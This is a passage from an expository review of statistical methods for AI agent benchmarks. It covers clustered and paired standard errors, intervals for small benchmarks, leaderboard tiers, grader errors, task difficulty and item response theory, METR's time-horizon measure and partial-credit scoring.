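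Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, a technique from the social sciences. The tester subtracts the overall average from every result, adds up the differences within each group of related questions, and squares each group's total. The standard error is the square root of the sum of those squares, divided by the number of questions. If results within groups are unrelated, the differences mostly cancel and the answer is close to the ordinary standard error, but if they rise and fall together, the totals are large and so is the standard error. With results from Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which repeats maths problems in several languages, and 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test.

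Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much more scores vary when tasks come from few sources, using GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each school maths problem from a template. Scores on samples of 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the sample contained ten variants of each of ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals were no wider for the ten-template samples and contained the true score only 51% of the time.

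Survey statisticians have a rule for predicting this. With m tasks from each source, the variance grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the share of the variance that lies between sources. On GSM-Symbolic ρ was about 0.74. On SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software projects, the median was only 0.034, and much of that arose because some projects have harder tasks than others. Even so, for 20 tasks from each of two projects the rule predicts a standard error 28% larger than for 40 tasks chosen at random. Qiu measured an increase of 25%.

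Clustered errors work badly when there are very few groups. Qiu tested a related method, resampling whole projects from the results. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one, because results from a single project can't show how projects differ. Taking ρ from earlier systems' published results and widening the ordinary interval to match raised that rate to 94% or 95%.

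Ignoring how tasks are grouped can also make equally good systems appear to differ. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulation of eight equally good systems on ten tasks from each of 40 software projects. An analysis that treated the tasks as independent declared at least one system better than another in 18.8% of trials.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

The simplest way to compare two scores combines their standard errors as √(SE_A² + SE_B²). This is valid if the agents attempted different tasks, but it wastes information if they attempted the same ones. A *paired comparison* subtracts one agent's pass rate from the other's on each task and calculates the standard error from those M differences. A task that is hard for both agents lowers both scores but has little effect on the difference. Miller gives an equivalent formula,

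SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B),

where r is the correlation between the agents' results across tasks.

Suppose two agents attempt 100 tasks once each, and the first passes 60 and the second 50. The unpaired standard error of the ten-point gap is 7.0 points. If the first agent solved 20 tasks that the second failed, and the second solved 10 that the first failed, the paired standard error is 5.4 points and the 95% interval just includes zero. If those counts were 12 and 2, the standard error would be 3.6 points and the interval would exclude zero. The scores are the same in both cases, so a reader who sees only the scores cannot tell whether the lead is significant.

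Pairing helps, but benchmarks need many tasks to detect small differences. In one example, Miller assumes success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, a correlation of 0.5 between the two models, and no run-to-run noise. Detecting a three-point difference 80% of the time then takes about 969 independent questions. Under the same assumptions, the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more between agents' general abilities, however many times the agents ran.

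Wang, unlike Miller, measured how much of the noise in real paired comparisons comes from runs and how much from tasks, using more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks. With one run per question, the standard error of a paired difference was usually close to that of a single model's score, √(p(1 − p)/M), where p is the model's accuracy and M is the number of questions. Readers can use this formula as a quick check when a leaderboard publishes no error bars. For example, two agents that each solve about 78% of 500 tasks need to be roughly 3.6 points apart before their difference is significant.

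Wang separated run-to-run noise from variation between questions and found that the noise was usually larger in paired comparisons. Models with similar overall scores tended to succeed on the same questions, so most of the variation between questions cancelled out. Repeated runs are therefore more useful for deciding which of two models is better than for estimating how well either would do on new tasks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical unpaired comparison needs a gap of 11 points to reach significance. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

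In another of Wang's examples, two versions of a model were trained differently from the same starting point, and one scored higher on SWE-bench Verified throughout training. An unpaired analysis could not distinguish them. A paired analysis put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive saved versions of each model raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

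Wang's benchmarks all mark answers right or wrong, and the analysis does not correct for related questions. The number of pairs also overstates the amount of evidence. *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (2026) points out that the comparisons are not independent, because every system on a leaderboard appears in many pairs.

Paired results also show where a gain came from. Milletarì and Kundu tested Qwen-3.8-27b on a benchmark of business tasks before and after further training. In the banking section, its mean pass rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%. It improved on 69 of the 104 tasks but got worse on 28, and 46 of the changes were statistically significant. Across the whole benchmark, the share of tasks it solved at least once in 20 runs barely changed, so the training had mostly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

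### Intervals for small benchmarks

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors to get a 95% interval assumes that errors in the score follow a bell curve. The central limit theorem justifies this for large numbers of independent tasks, but agent benchmarks often have fewer than a hundred. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known true accuracies and counted how often the intervals contained the true accuracy. Nominal 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

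The method fails when an agent passes every task or none. If an agent passes all 20 tasks, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. *Bootstrapping*, which resamples the observed results many times, fails in the same way because every resample is also perfect.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives for a single set of independent pass-or-fail results. The Wilson interval is a standard formula that works better near 0% and 100%. A Bayesian interval is calculated by treating every accuracy as equally likely at first, then updating on the results. With s successes and f failures, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), and the interval covers its central 95%. For 20 successes out of 20, the Bayesian interval runs from about 84% to 99.9%, and the Wilson interval is almost the same.

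Neither formula allows for repeated runs, so a tester who entered 66 tasks with five runs each as 330 results would be pooling runs again. For grouped or paired data, Bowyer and colleagues fit more elaborate Bayesian models. In their simulations, these models gave accurate intervals, while clustered and paired versions of the usual method did not. The main simulations somewhat favoured the Bayesian intervals because they drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that the intervals assumed. With other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual ones.

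Miller's advice and this warning are compatible. Bowyer and colleagues accept the usual method for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but they decline to name a size at which it becomes safe. They argue that the default should change because the alternatives are as easy to calculate and perform no worse on large benchmarks.

### Statistical ties at the top of a leaderboard

A leaderboard involves many comparisons, so some differences will look significant by chance. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, deal with this by replacing ranks with *tiers*. The highest-scoring agent leads the first tier. Each agent after that, in order of score, joins the current tier unless it is significantly worse than that tier's leader, in which case it starts a new one.

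The leading agent may owe its position partly to luck, which would exaggerate its advantage over the others, so Dong and colleagues test all pairs of agents together. For each pair, they divide the average difference per task by its paired standard error. They then shuffle the agents' names within each task many times, as if the agents were interchangeable, and record the largest ratio from each shuffle. Two agents count as different only if their original ratio is larger than nearly all of these. After finding a difference, they repeat the test on the remaining pairs with a threshold suited to the smaller number. The procedure aims to keep the chance of finding any false difference at 5%, and in simulations with ten equal agents the rate was between 3% and 6%.

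In September 2024, the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers. By September 2026 they spanned 3.6 points and formed one, and none of the 45 pairs differed significantly. The single tier is uncertain, since 59% of random resamples of the tasks gave two. The test could detect a gap of about 6.3 points 80% of the time, but neighbours in the top ten were at most 1.4 points apart. The top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0 also formed one tier. On OSWorld-Verified, where seven of the top ten had published results for each task, there were two tiers.

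*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), a separate analysis of SWE-bench Verified, suggests why the scores are so close. The leading agents all solve the same 285 tasks and all fail the same 51, so their scores can differ only on the other 164 of the 500. It finds three tiers in the top thirty, or two after a stricter correction for multiple comparisons.

Agents in the same tier are not necessarily equal, because the benchmark may have too few tasks to separate them. The boundaries are also partly arbitrary, since an agent at the bottom of one tier may be much closer to the leader of the next tier than to the leader of its own. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) describes an alternative that also uses paired tests but gives each system a range of possible ranks. In the version in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, a system's best possible rank is one more than the number of systems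 significantly better than it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of systems minus the number significantly worse than it. Applied to the SWE-bench top ten, this method would give every agent a range from first to tenth.

Errors in the benchmark's tests are larger than the gaps between these agents. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for half of the SWE-bench Verified tasks by adding tests for code that the originals did not check, then writing plausible but wrong repairs to find remaining gaps. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the repairs that had previously passed. Dong and colleagues found that the share rejected varied from 10.8% to 23.2% among the top thirty agents, with a median of 17.7%. After allowing for chance, this share differed between agents by about 2 points, while neighbours on the leaderboard were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

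Correcting the verdicts shrank the top tier of those thirty agents from 23 to five. It also reversed 8 of the 18 pairs of neighbours whose scores had differed. Yu and colleagues treat the reshuffling, including the leader's fall to fifth place, as evidence of inflated scores. But when Dong and colleagues deleted the same share of passes at random, about eight pairs swapped places too. The order of neighbours was mostly noise before the correction, so almost any change of that size would have rearranged them. The change in the top tier is stronger evidence that better tests alter the standings.

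### Errors that more runs cannot remove

A standard error measures how much results vary, so it doesn't reflect mistakes that a grader makes the same way every time. If a test always accepts a particular wrong repair, repeated runs make the task look easy and the agent look reliable. The top agent in Yu and colleagues' analysis scored 78.8% on SWE-bench Verified, with an ordinary 95% interval of about 75% to 82%, but only 62.2% under stronger tests. More runs would have narrowed the interval without correcting the inflated score.

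Graders also reject correct work. Dong and colleagues cite an audit of OSWorld in which about one in six runs marked as failed should have passed. None of the leaderboards they studied reports these errors for each agent, so they could only simulate the effect on the ranking. Their estimates also assume that the stronger SWE-bench tests are correct, which may not always be true.

The intervals also depend on the assumption that the tasks are a random sample, but benchmark makers choose tasks they can find, run and grade. An interval for generalized accuracy on SWE-bench Verified applies to hypothetical tasks like the 500 in the benchmark, all of which come from Python projects. It may be a poor guide to an agent's work in another language or on a company's private code. Milletarì and Kundu warn that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

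Even within one benchmark, the mix of tasks can change a score by more than the gaps between leading agents. When Qiu drew 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified by first choosing projects with equal probability, scores were 3 to 4 points too low on average, because small projects counted for more than they do in the full set. Qiu removed most of the error by reweighting the results by task difficulty, which required knowing how difficult the tasks were and what mix of tasks the score was meant to represent.

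## Measuring task difficulty and reporting results by level

Changing the mix of easy and hard tasks can affect a score more than a real difference in ability does. Evaluators can reweight a score to suit a different mix only if they know how hard the tasks are. They can measure difficulty in several ways, which do not always agree.

### When agents face different mixes of tasks

Suppose agent C completes 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, while agent D completes 95% and 40%. D is better at both levels. But if C attempts 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, and D attempts 20 easy and 80 hard, C scores 78% overall and D scores 51%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It disappears when both agents attempt the same mix of easy and hard tasks.

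| Tasks attempted | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| C: 80 easy, 20 hard; D: 20 easy, 80 hard | 78% | 51% |
| Both: 80 easy, 20 hard | 78% | 84% |
| Both: 50 easy, 50 hard | 60% | 67.5% |
| Both: 20 easy, 80 hard | 42% | 51% |

Agents on one leaderboard usually attempt the same tasks, so the reversal is more likely when a reader compares scores from two versions of a benchmark. It can also happen when a company compares agents by their success rates on its own work. If staff give the hardest jobs to the agent they trust most, that agent may look worse than the others.

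The remedy is to apply one mix to every agent. If wₗ is the share of tasks at level l in the chosen mix, and rₗ is an agent's pass rate at that level,

standardised score = Σₗ wₗ rₗ.

D leads C whatever the weights, because it is better at both levels. The weights can change the ranking when each agent is better at a different level. An agent E that completes 98% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones would beat D only if more than about 77% of the tasks were easy. Readers who have the results for each level can choose weights that match their own work.

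### Four measures of difficulty

The simplest measure of difficulty is a label from the task's writers. GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, has three levels. Rabanser and colleagues describe Level 1 tasks as simple lookups, Level 2 tasks as requiring multi-step reasoning, and Level 3 tasks as requiring an agent to coordinate several tools. Labels take little effort to produce and are available before anyone runs a test, but they reflect only what the writers expected to be hard.

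Questions that people label as harder are not always harder for AI systems. Question writers labelled GPQA-Diamond's science questions as hard undergraduate, hard graduate or expert level. When NIST estimated how difficult each question was for 22 language models, the three groups had almost the same median difficulty. They differed mainly in spread, which was widest for the undergraduate questions and narrowest for the expert ones. Subject was a better guide to difficulty, as chemistry questions were harder for the models than physics or biology questions. NIST suggests that people and language models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may not be accurate even for people. In either case, a table of GPQA-Diamond results by label would show little about how models perform as questions become harder for them.

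Human completion time has a familiar unit, and evaluators can measure it before any AI system attempts the task. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times only, which gives very slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average would.

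Time is an imperfect guide to difficulty because some quick tasks need a rare insight and some slow ones are merely tedious. To handle the most obvious cases, METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or copies of a model could share them. Skills that are easy for people but hard for machines are a bigger problem. METR (2026) reports, in a note on the limitations of its method, that the length of task models can handle is 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research, partly because the models perceive screens poorly. It also mentions an unexplained result from SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price, which ought to reflect the hours it takes, and a model's chance of success.

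A third option is to measure difficulty by the pass rates of other systems. This captures what is hard for AI, but it depends on which systems the evaluator includes, and it becomes outdated as systems improve. It cannot rank tasks that every system fails, and it makes faulty tasks look hard. A task like Terminal-Bench's query-optimize, whose tests were written for the wrong database software, could end up in the top difficulty level even if the work is routine.

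*General scales unlock AI evaluation* (Zhou et al., 2025) instead rates the abilities that a task demands. The paper introduces 18 rubrics for different kinds of demand, which a language model uses to rate each task. A task might demand much specialist knowledge but little planning. These ratings help explain why a task is hard, and they do not change when new systems appear. However, they depend on the choice of rubrics and on how well the language model applies them, so evaluators still need to check that systems fail more often on tasks with higher ratings.

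These measures suit different purposes. A company deciding which jobs to hand over to agents will find human completion time easier to use than a statistical estimate of difficulty. An evaluator comparing agents on a fair mix of tasks needs to know which tasks are hard for agents, so pass rates are more relevant.

### How reliability varies across GAIA's levels

Breaking results down by GAIA's levels can reveal how agents' consistency changes with difficulty. In Rabanser and colleagues' reliability study, outcome consistency usually moved in one direction from Level 1 to Level 3, rising for some models and falling for others. The researchers note that one might instead expect agents to be least consistent on tasks of medium difficulty, since they would nearly always pass the easy ones and nearly always fail the hard ones.

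This is probably because outcome consistency is lowest when an agent passes a task half the time. As tasks get harder, a strong agent that passes nearly all Level 1 tasks and about half of Level 3 tasks becomes less consistent, while a weak agent whose pass rate falls from about half to near zero becomes more consistent only because it fails almost every time. A breakdown of consistency by level is therefore hard to interpret without the pass rates beside it.

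Rabanser and colleagues found that most models' use of resources became less predictable on harder tasks. The effect was stronger in Gemini and many Claude models, which took more actions on these tasks. A user with a fixed budget would therefore have the most trouble predicting the cost of the hardest tasks. The models' stated confidence also predicted their success slightly less well as difficulty rose, though this varied considerably between models. They found no systematic link between a task's difficulty level and how well agents coped with faults or rephrased instructions.

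Small differences between levels are hard to establish because each level contains only some of the 165 tasks. For an agent with one run per task and a pass rate of 50%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±7.6 points on the whole set. For a single level, it would be ±13.2 points if the levels were equal in size, with 55 tasks each, and nearly ±20 points if the level had only 25 tasks. Comparing two levels combines the uncertainty of both, so with 55 tasks in each, pass rates near 50% would have to differ by almost 19 points for the difference to be statistically significant.

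To narrow these intervals, evaluators can add tasks, merge levels or fit a curve to all the results. A curve narrows them because results at one difficulty help to estimate success at another, but this works only if success follows the assumed shape.

### Item response theory

*Item response theory* provides such curves. Psychologists developed it for examinations, in which people of different ability answer questions of different difficulty. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a system with ability θ completes a task with difficulty b and discrimination a is

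P = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)]),

where exp[x] means the constant e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. The discrimination sets how steeply it changes around that point.

A system with an ability of 1 has a 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, chance of success on a task with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. If the difficulty is 2, the chance is 1/(1 + e), or 27%. If both tasks had a discrimination of 2, those chances would be 88% and 12%. Tasks with high discrimination therefore separate systems whose abilities are close to the task's difficulty. Tasks with a discrimination near zero reveal little about any system's ability. A negative discrimination means that stronger systems do worse, which can be a sign of a faulty grader.

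A program estimates ability, difficulty and discrimination together, because none of them can be observed directly. It takes a table of results with one row per system and one column per task, and searches for the values that make those results most probable. Passing tasks that other able systems fail raises a system's estimated ability more than passing tasks that nearly all of them pass. Evaluators can also compare systems that attempted different tasks, provided that enough tasks or systems overlap to put them all on one scale. In the example of agents C and D, the estimates would take into account that D had faced the harder set.

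The model assumes that one ability explains all the differences between systems. It also assumes that, once ability and difficulty are known, the result on one task gives no further information about the result on another. Related tasks and repeated runs can both violate this second assumption. For example, an agent may have a blind spot that makes it fail one task every time, even though its general ability suggests that it should pass about half the time. The version of the model in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) allows repeated runs of the same system on the same task to be correlated, and tasks from the same family to share some of their difficulty.

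The mixed model that NIST recommends is closely related but gives every task the same discrimination. It assumes that all the difficulties come from one distribution, so it can also estimate the difficulty of tasks that every system fails. Without an assumption like this, those tasks have no finite difficulty estimate, because any sufficiently large value would fit the results.

### When one ability is not enough

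The assumption of a single ability can fail for real agents. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Droid and Judy each passed every run of a task that the other never solved. If discrimination is positive, the model gives the abler agent a better chance on both tasks, so it can explain this result only as chance, which is very unlikely with five runs at each task.

According to Briggs, in *An Introduction to Multidimensional IRT with mirt*, using a single ability where several are at work can distort the estimates for both tasks and test-takers, and especially conclusions about growth over time. Multidimensional versions of the theory give each system several abilities. With two, the formula becomes

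log[ P / (1 − P) ] = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d,

where a₁ and a₂ measure how much the task depends on each ability and a higher d makes the task harder. A system can make up for a weakness in one ability with strength in the other. Droid and Judy could then each be stronger in a different ability.

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the American non-profit research institute Ai2, applies this method to results from 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions in 16 benchmarks. Ai2 did not specify which abilities the benchmarks were supposed to measure. The analysis produced two main dimensions, which the researchers identified as general reasoning and safety, and repeating it from scratch produced the same two each time. Ten of the 16 benchmarks came from a collection of safety tests, so the safety dimension is unsurprising. Ai2 acknowledges that a different set of benchmarks could produce different dimensions.

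BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, and evaluators usually group it with safety tests. Its scores correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and almost not at all with safety. One question, about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, tests for age bias, but a model also has to keep track of who is who and reason from the evidence given. A low BBQ score may therefore reflect poor reasoning rather than bias.

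Ai2 also found that items within a single benchmark can measure different abilities. WildJailbreak consists mostly of disguised harmful requests, but 250 of its 2,250 items are harmless requests that a model should answer. The harmful requests were more closely associated with safety and the harmless ones with general reasoning, so a single average score mixes the two abilities.

BenchMIRT used its estimates of abilities and questions to correctly predict 79% of results on held-back questions. A simpler method, which assumes that a model does about as well on each question as on the benchmark overall, predicted 70%. The ordinary average was still slightly better at ranking models by their performance on randomly chosen held-back questions. The models in Ai2's study all date from March 2025 or earlier, and its benchmarks consist of separate questions rather than long agent tasks, so these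 results may not carry over to current agents.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

Item response theory has no natural unit. If an evaluator adds 1 to every ability and every difficulty, the predictions stay the same, so an ability of 1 means nothing outside the model. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed a measure in hours and minutes instead. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the time humans take to complete tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. Nguyen and Fithian interpret this as item response theory with human time used as the measure of difficulty.

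METR, where Kwa and colleagues worked, starts with a suite of tasks and an estimate of how long each takes a skilled person. Version 1.1 of the suite, from January 2026, has 228 tasks lasting from about a second to more than 20 hours. Each agent attempts every task several times, and a program scores each run as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success p to the human time t:

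log[ p / (1 − p) ] = s × log₂(h / t).

Here log is the natural logarithm, h is the 50% horizon and s is the slope per doubling of task length. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. The program fits h and s to the agent's results, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. To get a confidence interval, METR repeats the fit many times on random resamples of the families, tasks and runs.

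Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6. At its 80% horizon, the odds of success are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, and dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings. The 80% horizon is therefore two hours divided by 2^2.31, or about 24 minutes. The same curve gives the other predictions in the table.

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
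| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

If the slope were 1 instead of 0.6, the 50% horizon would still be two hours, but the 80% horizon would be about 46 minutes. (METR's own formula takes natural logarithms of time, so a slope of 0.6 per doubling corresponds to about 0.87 there.)

These values resemble METR's original result for OpenAI's GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's time horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, which implies a slope of just under 0.6.

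The time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent works on it. Agents that succeed are typically several times faster than people. The human time is for a capable newcomer, such as a freelance contractor, because METR's tasks need little background knowledge. Someone who already knew the project might finish equivalent work much sooner.

### What METR has found

Between 2019 and 2025, the longest time horizon among the leading models doubled about every seven months. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 11 hours 59 minutes. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 and warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

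METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and finds that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete work that takes a person about a working week. Faisal gives the doubling time as roughly 3.6 months. METR also added a few open-ended tasks that people had to judge. For one, models had to design an evaluation that METR could use in its own research, and no design was good enough to use.

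A model's time horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it, just as an ordinary score depends on the mix of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models after METR removed 15 tasks, added 73 and revised 53. The table gives the 50% horizons of four of these models in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original suite | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
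| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

The new estimates generally fell within the old intervals, and METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. But estimates for older models tended to fall and those for newer models tended to rise, so the trend became steeper. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR had no strict rule for selecting tasks and thinks the new ones probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

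### Whether human time measures difficulty for AI

The horizon formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this using 26 AI models' results on the 228 tasks. They fitted a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty and allowed individual tasks to lie above or below it.

Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. The flexible curve also predicted held-back results better than METR's straight line. Nguyen and Fithian show that equal steps on METR's chart do not always represent equal gains in ability, though they do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

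The human times are uncertain. METR could not get valid times for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and used experts' estimates instead. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and Faisal reports that most of the times in the November suite are estimates too. In an analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) calculated that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of experts' estimates within a factor of four. The longest times are probably overestimates, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

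Other corrections raise the estimated horizons instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, counted failed human attempts as evidence that a task takes longer than its successful times suggest, which raised horizons by 28% to 47%. METR had left these attempts out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which supports METR's view that the trend is more trustworthy than the horizon of any one model.

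An error that grows with task length could still distort the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. METR acknowledges that a consistent error in the estimates for long tasks could have led it to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

### How the curve and a few long tasks affect the estimate

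Failures on very easy tasks can lengthen the 50% horizon. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted slope shallower, and the curve then stays above 50% for longer tasks. METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, then refitted the curve. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

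METR tried other curves. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Giving every model the same slope predicted held-out results best. Most alternatives stayed within METR's published intervals, which often extend from half the estimate to double it.

METR says the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. *How to game the METR plot* criticises the original suite for having only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered for leading models, so passing one or two more could considerably lengthen a model's horizon. Many of those tasks involved cybersecurity contests or training models, which AI companies were already trying to improve at. METR responded to the shortage by adding long tasks in version 1.1, which reduced the upper limit of Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

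A few tasks could still have a large effect on a model's horizon. Opus 4.6's horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes on all 228 tasks, but it fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the 15% that are public. Much of the difference came from four AI research tasks that Opus 4.6 passed in most or all of its runs and Opus 4.5 had failed at least half the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and the successes may well be real.

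### Horizons outside METR's suite

The largest disagreements concern real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the companies' figures at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google.

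Some of this gap may come from the method. METR had not measured these horizons, so Naam estimates them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks into one scale. Tasks that no agent could complete would also lower an 80% horizon. If 15% of the tasks that staff hand over are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to succeed on 80% overall. Naam discusses both objections, along with the possibility that Anthropic, which has published less data of this kind, is far ahead.

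A large gap would still be consistent with METR's warnings. Its tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored by a program, whereas work in a company usually depends on context and on other people. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which calculated horizons for mathematical programming puzzles, likewise treats horizons as summaries of one benchmark that depend on the choice of people, tasks and runs, rather than as fixed properties of a model. The evidence therefore counts against using METR's horizons to predict success in an office, but not against using them to compare models on tasks like METR's.

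### A horizon is also one number

A time horizon is easier to understand than a percentage, but it still reduces an agent's results to one number. Also reporting the 80% horizon adds less than it seems to, because METR calculates both from the same two-parameter curve. The agent's results on long tasks therefore affect its 80% horizon. An agent that gets better at the longest tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon because the curve becomes shallower.

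The curve also doesn't show whether an agent succeeds consistently on the same task. GPT-5's 50% horizon fell between 90 minutes and three hours. On tasks that take people that long, it succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, in no run on another third, and in some runs on the rest. Given a two-hour job, it would usually have either succeeded reliably or failed every time, and a user could not have told which from the horizon.

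For users who need high reliability, the curve in the worked example would put the 99% horizon at about 36 seconds, but METR considers such estimates meaningless with its present data. It calculates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, no agent could reach 99% success at any length, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

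METR's main reply is that it designed the measure to track progress over many years. When horizons range from seconds to hours, a twofold error for one model barely affects the trend. This is a good reason to plot horizons over time, but it does not help someone choosing between two current models. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing two more charts with every set of horizons. One shows each model's estimated chance of success at every task length, and the other shows how closely the time tasks take humans tracks their difficulty for AI.

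## Partial credit and continuous scores for task results

METR's time horizons, like most benchmark scores, are calculated from runs graded as pass or fail. An agent that meets nine of a task's ten requirements gets a 0, the same as one that never started. Programs that pass a speed test all get a 1, even if one runs ten times faster than required and another barely passes. Partial credit distinguishes between failed runs, and a measured quantity such as speed can also distinguish between successful ones.

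### Checkpoints, requirement trees and progress rates

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, simulate a small software company and give agents 175 office and programming tasks. Each task has several checkpoints, which carry more points the more they matter to the task. In one task the agent must copy a code repository, build the program and start a server, and a short script checks each of these. A run's score is

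½ × (points earned / points available) + ½ × (1 if the run passed every checkpoint, otherwise 0).

A run that earns three of four points scores 0.375, half the fraction of points it earned, while a run that earns all four scores 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3% with partial credit. These figures imply that it earned only about a quarter of the points on the tasks it failed, so most of its failures were probably not near misses.

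Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) needed a more detailed scheme for *PaperBench*, because its agents have to reproduce the results of whole machine-learning papers without the original code. For each of 20 papers, they worked with one of its authors to write a tree of requirements. The root covers the paper's main contributions, the branches break these into smaller outcomes, and each leaf is a single check that passes or fails. The trees have 8,316 leaves in total. Each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it. If one part with a weight of 2 scores 50% and another with a weight of 1 scores 80%, the branch above them scores (2 × 50 + 80) / 3 = 60%. The weights reflect each part's importance, which may differ from its difficulty.

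Some leaves check whether the code looks correct, some whether it ran, and some whether the results match the paper. Matching the results would be enough to define success, but the other leaves give an agent credit for sound code that it never got to work. Credit for code alone can be misleading. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on a cheaper version of the benchmark that checks only the code, compared with 24.4% on the full version, and its scores on the two were only weakly correlated (0.48).

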